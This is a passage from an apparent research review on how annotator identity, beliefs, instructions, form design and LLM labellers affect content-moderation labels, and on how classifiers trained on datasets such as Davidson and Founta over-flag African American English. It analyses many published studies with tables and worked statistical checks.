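Where such evidence is missing, an auditor can still ask how much bias would change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant in the United States is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that the difference partly reflected different rates of reoffending. But the data recorded arrests rather than offences, and white offenders may be less likely to be arrested.

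Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, which would mean that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught. The true error rates would then depend on whether COMPAS had given these people high or low scores, which nobody can observe. Under most of the possibilities, the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants would be larger than the measured ones. So the arrest data neither prove nor disprove the critics' explanation.

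The same calculation works for a moderation classifier. In the worked example, an audit against the labels finds a false positive rate of zero for group B. If 80 of the group's 280 "violation" labels were wrong, the true rate would be 80/800 = 10%, and if 180 were wrong, it would be 20%. An auditor who published that range beside the zero would at least show how much the result depends on trusting the labellers.

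## Experiments on who labels and how they are asked

Researchers can give the same posts to different people, or give similar people different instructions, and compare the labels. This shows how much labels depend on something other than the post. It doesn't show whose labels are right, because these studies have no independent record of the correct labels. The evidence is stronger for instructions than for identity, because researchers can assign instructions at random but can't assign race, age or political outlook. A link between those traits and the labels may therefore have some other cause.

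### Racist beliefs and ratings of the same posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords, with no overlap. About 85% of the labellers were white and 13% were Black. After rating the posts, they filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. The one on racist beliefs used items from the Modern Racism Scale, an established psychological test of resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

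The table gives the correlations between labellers' attitudes and their average ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect link, and 0 means no link.

| Labeller's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English posts rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | not significant |
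| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Racist-belief scores account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts (0.57² is about 33%), but for less than 1% of the variation for posts in African American English. The first figure is high partly because the belief scale and the post ratings can measure the same opinion. For example, someone who agrees with the anti-Black post asking why there is no white history month will probably score higher on the scale and also see little racism in the post. Such a labeller would still let through posts that a platform's rules forbid.

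Their second study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 labellers and 571 posts, of which 113 were anti-Black and 270 were in African American English. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black labellers rated each post. Labellers with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a coefficient of −0.13) and less racist (−0.19). For posts in African American English, the link between racist beliefs and higher offensiveness ratings was similar in size (0.13) but just missed statistical significance, and racist beliefs were not significantly linked to ratings of racism.

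In the second study, conservative politics was more clearly associated with harsher ratings of African American English (0.14 for offensiveness and 0.21 for racism). But these posts could also contain swearwords and slurs. In the first study, conservatives and people with traditional values found ordinary swearing more offensive, so some of this association may come from the swearing rather than the dialect. Sap and colleagues present the under-rating of anti-Black posts alongside the over-rating of African American English, but their evidence for the under-rating is much stronger.

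They had also expected white labellers to rate African American English more harshly than Black labellers did, but found no significant difference. Black labellers rated the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white labellers did, at 3.85 out of 5 against 3.59. In this study, at least, recruiting more Black labellers without asking about anyone's beliefs would have changed the labels very little.

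### Labellers who share the identity under discussion

Members of a group may notice insults that outsiders miss, or know that a phrase outsiders find shocking is friendly. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this at Google in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. A contractor recruited three pools of American labellers: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. They judged whether the comments contained toxicity, insults, threats, profanity or attacks on identity. The instructions defined toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion.

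On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The difference in toxicity ratings between the control and African American pools could be due to chance. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. However, the control pool saw slightly more insults than the African American pool did.

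These averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from another pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of the comments on which the two averages were equal. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using labellers from the group concerned.

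The support is weaker than it looks. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people, so a random selection would give a figure close to 71%. Two sets of five people from the same pool would also differ by a full point on some comments, so an unknown part of the 12% is due to chance. But recruitment may have hidden real differences. Applicants had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, and the contractor kept those who matched best. The questions avoided ambiguous examples about the two groups, but the test may still have favoured people who thought like the researchers.

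Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in *ModelCitizens* when they matched labellers to the target of each post. They took machine-written posts about eight groups and had each post rated by three members of the group it was about and three outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often gave the harsher verdict. This varied by group, though. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than group members did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic.

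Here too, some of the disagreement is due to chance. Agreement among the labellers ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rough calculation, which treats every rating as a yes or no, suggests that at the lower end of that range, two panels of three from the same population would disagree on about a quarter of posts. The consistent direction of the disagreement within particular groups is therefore better evidence than the 27.5%.

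Some groups judge hatred aimed at them more strictly than other people do, while others judge it more leniently. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels that some 8,500 people had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. They compared each group's labels with everyone else's on posts that attacked that group. Of 29 groups, ten were significantly stricter, six were more lenient, and 13 showed no significant difference. When they compared every group of labellers on every kind of target, 900 of 1,950 combinations (46%) showed a significant difference. For example, younger labellers tended to see less hate than older ones.

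Members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves, and stresses that attitudes to these words vary within communities. A labeller from the relevant group may therefore understand a post better than an outsider but still not represent the views of the whole group.

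### Group averages and individual labellers

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. Black labellers rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white labellers, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or by level of education. The resulting dataset, POPQUORN, also covers three other language tasks.

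Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with an earlier project's scores for the same comments. White labellers' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the older scores, while those of Black and Asian labellers had correlations of about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier labellers were probably mostly white. But the gap could appear without any racial difference in judgement, because an average of several ratings is steadier than a single rating and so matches other scores better. About nine people rated each comment, and in a sample that mirrors the US population most of them would be white. If six white people and one Black person rated a typical comment, and everyone judged alike, a correlation of 0.66 for the white average would imply one of about 0.42 for the single Black rating, given the level of agreement in this study.

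Group differences also appear in tasks that leave less room for opinion. In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked 98 people from seven ethnic groups to guess the incomes of people in portraits. The labeller's ethnicity affected the guesses, but the ethnicity of the person in the portrait affected them more. They found no significant evidence that labellers treated portraits of their own group differently. Another 210 people drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in street photographs. Their accuracy also varied with ethnicity, but not with sex.

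Racial stereotypes seem unlikely to affect where someone draws a box around a van. The difference between ethnic groups may reflect something else, such as working conditions or where people live. Haliburton and colleagues say the cause is unclear, and they warn against assuming that the most accurate group would do best at other tasks. In moderation studies too, a difference between ethnic groups of labellers does not by itself show prejudice.

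Some of the apparent group differences in POPQUORN may come from a few harsh individuals. The original analysis accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for differences in how harshly individuals rate. Suppose a group has 30 labellers who rate 50 comments each, and their personal averages typically vary by 0.6 points. The uncertainty in the group's average is then about 0.6/√30 = 0.11 points. Treating the 1,500 ratings as if they came from 1,500 people, with a typical spread of one point, would give an uncertainty of only 1/√1,500 = 0.03, which could make a few harsh labellers look like a harsh group.

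Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN, allowing for how harshly each person rated in general. No characteristic of the labellers had a clear effect on its own. Of the seven effects that remained, five were features of the comments, such as the number of hateful words. The other two combined a labeller characteristic with a comment feature. Hateful words raised the ratings of older labellers more than those of younger ones, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. Maurer and colleagues also found no clear effect of any labeller characteristic on its own in part of the dataset that Giorgi and colleagues had used. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so these results don't prove that the groups are identical, but the original figures for race and age now look too precise.

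The best-known null result on annotator gender is weak evidence about moderation, because none of the tasks studied involved toxicity or hate speech. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, compared men's and women's labels on four language tasks and found almost no significant differences, except that men chose more middling answers when judging whether a text was positive or negative. For one task, labelling the emotions in news headlines, there were only three men and three women. Six people can be split into a group of three men and a group of three women in 20 ways, and two of those splits would give the most extreme difference, one in each direction. Even that difference would therefore arise by chance one time in ten, so the test was unlikely to detect any effect of gender.

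Findings on toxicity are more mixed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines polarised labels, where ratings cluster at opposite ends of the scale, and identifies labellers' ethnicity and gender as consistent causes. Giorgi and colleagues likewise found that men and women differ in how they judge hate aimed at some targets.

A separate objection is that even a real group average is a poor guide to any one member, and treating it as one is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group information helps predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. They trained a model to predict each person's labels from that person's other labels. They then added the labellers' gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and in a control version they shuffled people between groups at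 random. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either the original model or the control. For men's labels, the F1 score was 68.0 without the groups, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with the shuffled ones.

But the model already had about 22 labels per person, so the test shows only that group membership adds little to what someone's own labels reveal. Orlikowski and colleagues say the result doesn't make group information useless. Suppose one group of labellers calls 45% of certain borderline posts violations and another group calls 55% violations. Knowing a labeller's group would let someone guess a single label correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But over 10,000 such posts, the choice of group would change the number of violation labels from 4,500 to 5,500. Group averages can therefore matter to someone recruiting hundreds of labellers, even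 though they are a poor way to judge any one of them.

### Rules, opinions, order and context

Instructions can change labels more than any demographic difference described so far. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave their personal view, another applied detailed written guidelines, and the third got only a short definition of hate speech. The last column of the table shows Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

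| What labellers received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The instructions were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that the detailed guidelines caused the higher agreement. A short definition did no better than asking for opinions, probably because people filled its gaps with their own views. Röttger and colleagues argue that asking for opinions and giving detailed guidelines are both legitimate but serve different purposes. Asking for opinions suits research into what people find hateful. A company that wants a classifier to enforce its policy needs labellers who apply that policy.

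Most of the studies of identity and belief asked labellers for their opinions. Sap and colleagues deliberately gave no definition of toxicity, and Pei and Jurgens asked how offensive people thought a comment was. The differences these studies found may therefore be larger than those among labellers who work from a detailed rulebook like TikTok's. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues tested the effect of guidelines directly in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*. People from four demographic backgrounds labelled arguments in the same documents under four guidelines, and the level of bias varied widely with the guideline.

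Labellers can agree closely and still produce unfair labels. If a rule says that any use of a certain slur is a violation, they can apply it in perfect agreement and mark every friendly use of the word as a violation. Whoever wrote the rule has then made the judgement, but other people can inspect and challenge a written rule, unlike a labeller's private opinion. Labellers also still rely on personal judgement wherever the rule has gaps. Röttger and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, which prompted labellers to think about dialect, reduced racial bias but did not remove it.

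Labellers may also agree because disagreement costs them money. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling, describes workers who fear losing pay and so give the answers they think the client wants. A platform that rewards labellers for matching one another could get very consistent labels without learning whether the labellers believe them.

The order in which people see material could also affect their labels, but there is little direct evidence. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) argues that instructions can prime labellers to look for a problem and that releasing information in stages can anchor them to what they saw first, but it reports no experiment of its own. Goyal and colleagues showed every pool the same comments in the same shuffled order, so order is unlikely to explain the differences between pools. It could still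 have shifted everyone's ratings, for instance if an ordinary insult seemed mild after a threat. Measuring that effect would require randomly varying the order.

To study the effect of missing context, Suvarna and colleagues had an LLM write an earlier comment and a reply for each post, in one harmless version and one harmful version. With this context, labels on posts about Muslims, women and Black people changed more often from harmless to toxic, while labels on posts about the other five groups changed more often from toxic to harmless. Context also increased agreement between group members and outsiders on posts about Black people and Asians, but reduced it on posts about the other groups. So a platform can't assume that showing labellers the whole conversation will make them more lenient or more likely to agree.

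The labellers in that study saw each post on its own before they saw it in a conversation. Anyone who rated both versions may have stuck to their first verdict, so the study may understate the effect of context. The invented conversations may also differ from real ones, where people often know each other and refer to past conversations.

### Language models as labellers

Platforms and researchers increasingly use LLMs to supply labels, either alone or as a first draft for people to check. A model could repeat the skews of human labellers, add its own, or both. One common idea is to tell the model to answer as a persona, such as a 60-year-old conservative Christian woman, in the hope of getting varied labels without hiring a varied panel.

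Giorgi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Solar, a small open model. For each of the 136,000 human labels, they gave Solar the traits of the person who supplied it and asked it to label the same post. These personas made little difference: only 65 of the 1,950 combinations of labeller and target (3.3%) showed a significant difference, compared with 46% for people. In the 36 combinations where both the humans and the model showed a skew, the two skews were almost unrelated in direction and strength (a correlation of −0.1). Three other small models gave similar results.

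The model did reproduce one human skew, in that both real and simulated men saw more hate against gay people than other labellers did. It also produced marked skews of its own. When it played a Christian, its labels on attacks against bisexual people differed from those of its other personas 27% of the time, and about 92% of those differing labels were more lenient. A platform that relied on such personas would get labels that mostly agree across personas, with a few differences that exaggerate stereotypes.

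Giorgi and colleagues compared Solar's personas with one another, so any bias that appeared under every persona, such as a tendency to mislabel African American English, would cancel out. The low figure of 3.3% therefore doesn't mean that Solar was fairer than people.

A more recent audit, *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), used no personas. It tested three small open models on tweets that people had already labelled, looking for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable rather than the most accurate one. The table shows the models' errors, measured against the human labels.

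| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr seldom called anything offensive, while Mistral and Qwen called more than half of the non-hateful tweets hateful. Kotte describes these as opposite tendencies, leniency and overcorrection. But on offensive language, all three models missed a larger share of the offensive content than the share of inoffensive content they wrongly flagged, so overcorrection describes Mistral and Qwen only on hate speech. The same model can apparently flag too much on one question and too little on a similar one.

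All three models also understated opposition to abortion. People labelled 67.5% of a set of tweets as opposed to it, but the models labelled only 28% to 44% that way. Changing the prompt didn't close the gap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's figure from 44% to 54%, while adding language about safety and fairness lowered it to 37%.

Zephyr's results on hate speech show that comparing totals can mislead. In a sample of 500 tweets, human labellers marked 215 (43%) as hateful, and Zephyr marked the same share. But Zephyr missed about 68 of those 215 and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so the errors cancelled out in the total. If the missed tweets had attacked one group and the wrongly flagged ones had come from another, the total would have hidden both problems.

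Kotte tested models from 2023 and 2024 that are much weaker than those available now, so his error rates can't be used to judge current systems. He also can't tell whether a wish to seem acceptable caused the errors, since the models differ in training data and several other ways. Because he took the human labels as correct, his audit detects only the skews that models add.

Human review may not remove a model's bias. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from having people write labels to having them verify a model's suggestions. They report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. A dataset can then contain human-approved labels that no person would have chosen without the model's suggestion.

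### From different labels to different classifiers

These comparisons of labels cannot show whether a difference survives training, which can amplify it or cancel it. The groups who called 45% and 55% of certain borderline posts violations could produce classifiers that disagree about every one of those posts, while groups at 30% and 40% could produce identical classifiers. The size of a difference between labellers is therefore a poor guide to its effect on users.

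Sap and colleagues compared their labellers' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of labellers who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of labellers who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that biased labels caused it, because the people in the study had not labelled Perspective's training data. Haliburton and colleagues say they did not explore how their labellers' differences would affect a trained system. Measuring that effect requires training otherwise identical classifiers on different people's labels and comparing what they flag.

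## Experiments that trace bias from labels into classifiers

Several teams have trained classifiers on human labels and measured the bias the classifiers learned. In the best-known results, classifiers trained on public hate-speech datasets flag tweets in African American English far more often than other tweets. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from labellers and how much from the way researchers collected the tweets.

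### Harsher verdicts on African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two datasets that were widely used at the time. The Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets that online workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset has almost 100,000 tweets, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

Neither dataset records an author's race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect with an existing program. The program had been trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with census data, to learn which words are typical of areas with many African American or many white residents. It estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English. This probability correlated with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset (0.42) and the "abusive" label in the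 Founta dataset (0.36). Its correlation with "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset was close to zero (−0.06), so labellers tended to treat the dialect as offensive rather than hateful.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets that were not in its training data. Each figure in the table is the share of tweets with a different label that the classifier wrongly gave the label shown.

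| Training dataset | Wrong verdict | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | None of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Even by the standard of the labels they were trained on, both classifiers were too harsh on African American English and too lenient on white-aligned English. Comparing accuracy would have hidden this, because the Davidson classifier matched the labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Labellers had called nearly all the tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier could score well on them by doing the same.

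The 46.3%, however, is the rate for all tweets with a label other than "offensive", including hate speech, and not just for harmless tweets. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, counted the labels in the same dataset. Labellers had called 93.2% of the tweets in African American English offensive, 4.0% hateful and only 2.8% neutral. The Davidson classifier also gave wrong "hate speech" verdicts, at rates of 0.8% for African American English and 3.8% for white-aligned English. Combining the label proportions with these rates and the Davidson rates in the table gives accuracies within a point of those that Sap and colleagues reported, so the two counts seem to match. If they do, hate speech makes up about 59% of the tweets behind the 46.3% figure, compared with 13% of those behind the 9.0%. The classifier may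 have called many of these hateful tweets merely offensive, so its error rate on neutral tweets could be much higher or lower than 46.3%.

Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on two other collections of tweets, which gives a better idea of what users would experience. In the first collection, they compared tweets whose dialect was estimated with at least 80% certainty. The Davidson classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probabilities of a tweet being "abusive" were 24.6% for African American English and 11.4% for white-aligned tweets.

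The second collection held 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, 374 of them African American. The gap was smaller here. The rates for African American and white authors were 20.0% and 13.5% with the Davidson classifier, and 10.8% and 7.4% with the Founta classifier. A smaller gap is expected because many African Americans write in other varieties of English some or all of the time. But this test doesn't depend on the dialect program, which might exaggerate the gap by reacting to the same swearwords as the classifiers.

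Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in five datasets, including these two. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only counts of words and short phrases, and ran it on samples from two sets of tweets. One set contained 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was typical of Black areas, and the other contained 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white areas. The table gives the main verdict for each dataset.

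| Who labelled the training tweets | Verdict | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Online workers (Davidson) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Online workers (Founta) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

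Only the classifier trained on the 2016 researchers' dataset applied any label more often to white-aligned tweets. That label was racism, and the classifier applied it to at most 0.3% of tweets. Activists' labels also produced a gap, so choosing labellers who care about racism does not seem to be enough to prevent one. Such labellers may not know the dialect they are judging. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked whether they understood English well enough.

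The Founta classifier also classified black-aligned tweets as spam 1.9 times as often as white-aligned ones. Prejudice about aggression would not explain this difference. The classifier may react to unfamiliar language more generally, or the two sets of tweets may differ in content.

### What naming the dialect changed

To test whether labellers' ignorance of dialect plays a part, Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five ratings of each tweet under three conditions, with different workers for each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. About 75% of the workers were white.

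Each participant said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. A "no" counted as 0, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "yes" as 1. These are the results for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw | "Yes", could offend anyone | Mean score, could offend anyone | Mean score, offends the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| The tweet and its dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
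| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Naming a post's dialect lowered the mean score for whether it could offend anyone by a fifth, from 0.55 to 0.44. The posts stayed the same, so word lists and differences in vocabulary can't explain the drop. It is the study's best evidence that labellers contribute to the gap. Naming the dialect had no statistically significant effect on how offended workers themselves felt, but suggesting the author's race did.

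The experiment is weaker evidence about why the labels changed. Workers who were told a tweet's dialect may have realised that a phrase was ordinary, or they may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, which Sap and colleagues accept as a possibility. Another experiment could separate these explanations by teaching workers what particular phrases mean without mentioning race. Nobody established which tweets were abusive, so some of the drop in offensive labels could also come from workers excusing tweets that were.

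Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the ratings from the priming experiment, so they have one experiment on labellers and another on classifiers, but none that connects the two.

### Word lists, swearing and real differences

A gap like this can arise even if labellers make no mistakes. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), treats the choice of posts, the words in them and the labelling as separate sources of bias. Abuse makes up no more than 3% of tweets, so to get enough examples, researchers usually search for words that often appear in it. The Davidson dataset came from a search for terms listed on Hatebase, an online hate-speech vocabulary.

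Suppose two groups each write 10,000 tweets, and 500 of each group's tweets are offensive. A dataset is built by selecting tweets that contain words from a list. The list includes some ordinary words that group A uses, so it selects 100 offensive and 100 harmless tweets from group A. From group B it selects 475 offensive tweets and 25 harmless ones. Even if every label were correct, 50% of group A's tweets in the dataset and 95% of group B's would be labelled offensive, although the true rate is 5% for both. A classifier trained on this dataset could then learn to treat group B's everyday vocabulary as a sign of offence, because it has seen few harmless tweets that use it.

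The Davidson dataset looks much like this. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that labellers had called 51.8% of its tweets in standard American English neutral, compared with 2.8% of those in African American English. Labellers seem unlikely to find so few tweets neutral in an ordinary sample of any dialect. Davidson and colleagues think the search over-sampled African American English because people on Twitter used some of the terms associated with its speakers more often than other terms on the list.

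According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), the Founta dataset relies least on keywords of the three datasets compared there. Its creators began with a random sample, then added tweets that had a negative tone and at least one listed word. The gap is still large. With spam left out, labellers called 80.5% of the standard English tweets neutral, compared with 13.2% of the African American English ones. So the Davidson search can't be the whole explanation. But the added tweets could account for part of the gap in the Founta dataset too, and analysing only the randomly drawn tweets would show how much.

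In the HateXplain dataset, the gap runs the other way. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that its labellers had called 15.3% of the posts in African American English hateful and 45.6% neutral, against 35.0% and 38.3% of those in standard English. The likelier reason is that some of the posts come from Gab, a platform known for far-right groups, which supplies a lot of hate speech in standard English, though HateXplain's labellers may instead have been fairer. The source of the posts can therefore reverse the apparent bias. Garg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the source of the text mattered more than the sampling method.

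A shortage of African American English in training is a less likely cause of the bias. The Davidson dataset has about twice as many tweets in African American English as in standard English. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a classifier on a balanced version with 3,000 tweets in each dialect, and it classified 95.1% of the tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 94.1% for a classifier trained on a random sample of the same size. The balanced version kept the original mix of labels, so it was unlikely to remove bias from the labelling or the search for tweets.

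#### How much the words explain

Davidson and colleagues repeated their test on two sets of tweets, one containing the spelling of the n-word that many African Americans use among themselves and the other containing a common sexist insult. Most gaps between black-aligned and white-aligned tweets narrowed, and some reversed. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the Davidson classifier called 57.8% of black-aligned tweets hate speech, against 64.5% of white-aligned ones. It called nearly all the rest offensive, so tweets containing the word were almost always flagged, at a rate above 99% for both groups.

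Those two words explain only part of the gap. The n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the sexist insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Flagging every tweet that contained either word would add at most 3.3 percentage points to the difference between the groups. The Davidson classifier labelled 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive, a difference of 13.8 points. At least three quarters of that difference must come from something else, which may include other swearwords.

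Swearing in general seems to account for much of the link between African American English and abuse labels. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted 75,023 tweets from the Founta dataset into 30 topics by the words that tended to appear together. Most topics had little connection with dialect, but one, which they named "cursing", was strongly linked to both African American English and the abuse label. They estimated that this topic would make up over half the text of a tweet with an 80% probability of being in African American English. Many of the tweets typical of the topic were not clearly abusive. Davidson and Bhattacharya warn that the program that identifies dialect may use the same words as cues, which would artificially strengthen the link between the topic and the dialect.

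In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets. They took about 6,000 tweets in African American English that contained swearwords and replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning. The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier labelled "offensive" fell from 96.2% to 64.1%. The share that the Founta classifier labelled "abusive" fell from 67.8% to 51.0%, and the share it labelled "hate" fell from 27.9% to 5.5%.

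The size of this effect is uncertain. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swearwords and kept exactly the same meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and found an effect in the same direction, but the results depended heavily on the list of replacement words. Neither experiment compared this effect with the effect of removing swearwords from standard English, so the drop does not measure how much of the dialect gap is due to swearing.

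Harris and colleagues also found that four kinds of African American English grammar made little difference to how often the Davidson classifier labelled tweets offensive. It labelled 28.5% of all their tweets offensive, and between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets with each kind of grammar. This is a weak test, because the tweets without those features were also in African American English, so a classifier that penalised the whole dialect would give the same result. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools on tweets, YouTube comments and interviews. Most of the tools still showed bias against African American English in most settings after statistical controls for grammar, types of word and meaning.

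#### The assumption of equal toxicity

Sap and colleagues state that their tests on other tweets assume that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects. If that is false, part of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a similar assumption in their own tests, although they would expect white-aligned tweets to contain more racism, since African Americans are so often its targets.

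What counts as toxic also depends on the rule. Flagging a friendly swearword is a mistake if the rule forbids only hostile language, but not if it forbids all swearing. Sap and colleagues illustrate such mistakes with sentences that speakers of African American English understand as harmless. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday".

Pairs like these avoid the assumption, because both sentences have the same content. Researchers could also avoid it by asking people who know the dialect to carefully judge each tweet in a random sample, then measuring classifiers' errors against those judgments. Neither method shows whether biased labels or a biased search caused a gap. To find that out, researchers have to train classifiers on different labels for the same posts.

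### Changing the labels and keeping the posts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, studied how the design of a labelling form affects classifiers trained on the resulting labels. They took 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset, ignored the existing labels, and randomly assigned 917 American labellers to five versions of a form. All five versions used the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Each tweet received three labels under each version.

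| Version of the form | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

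Splitting the questions across two screens raised the share of "offensive" labels by about seven percentage points. Because assignment was random, the form very likely caused the difference. Labellers may have taken the quickest route through the single screen, and those who went through all their tweets twice may have grown tired. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

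They then trained a classifier on the labels from each version of the form, using 2,250 of the tweets, and compared the classifiers' predictions on the other 750. For hate speech, the classifiers agreed with one another more than the labels had. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the majority labels from different versions agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, and the classifiers' predictions at 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have cancelled much of the disagreement, as would be expected if many of the differences were random.

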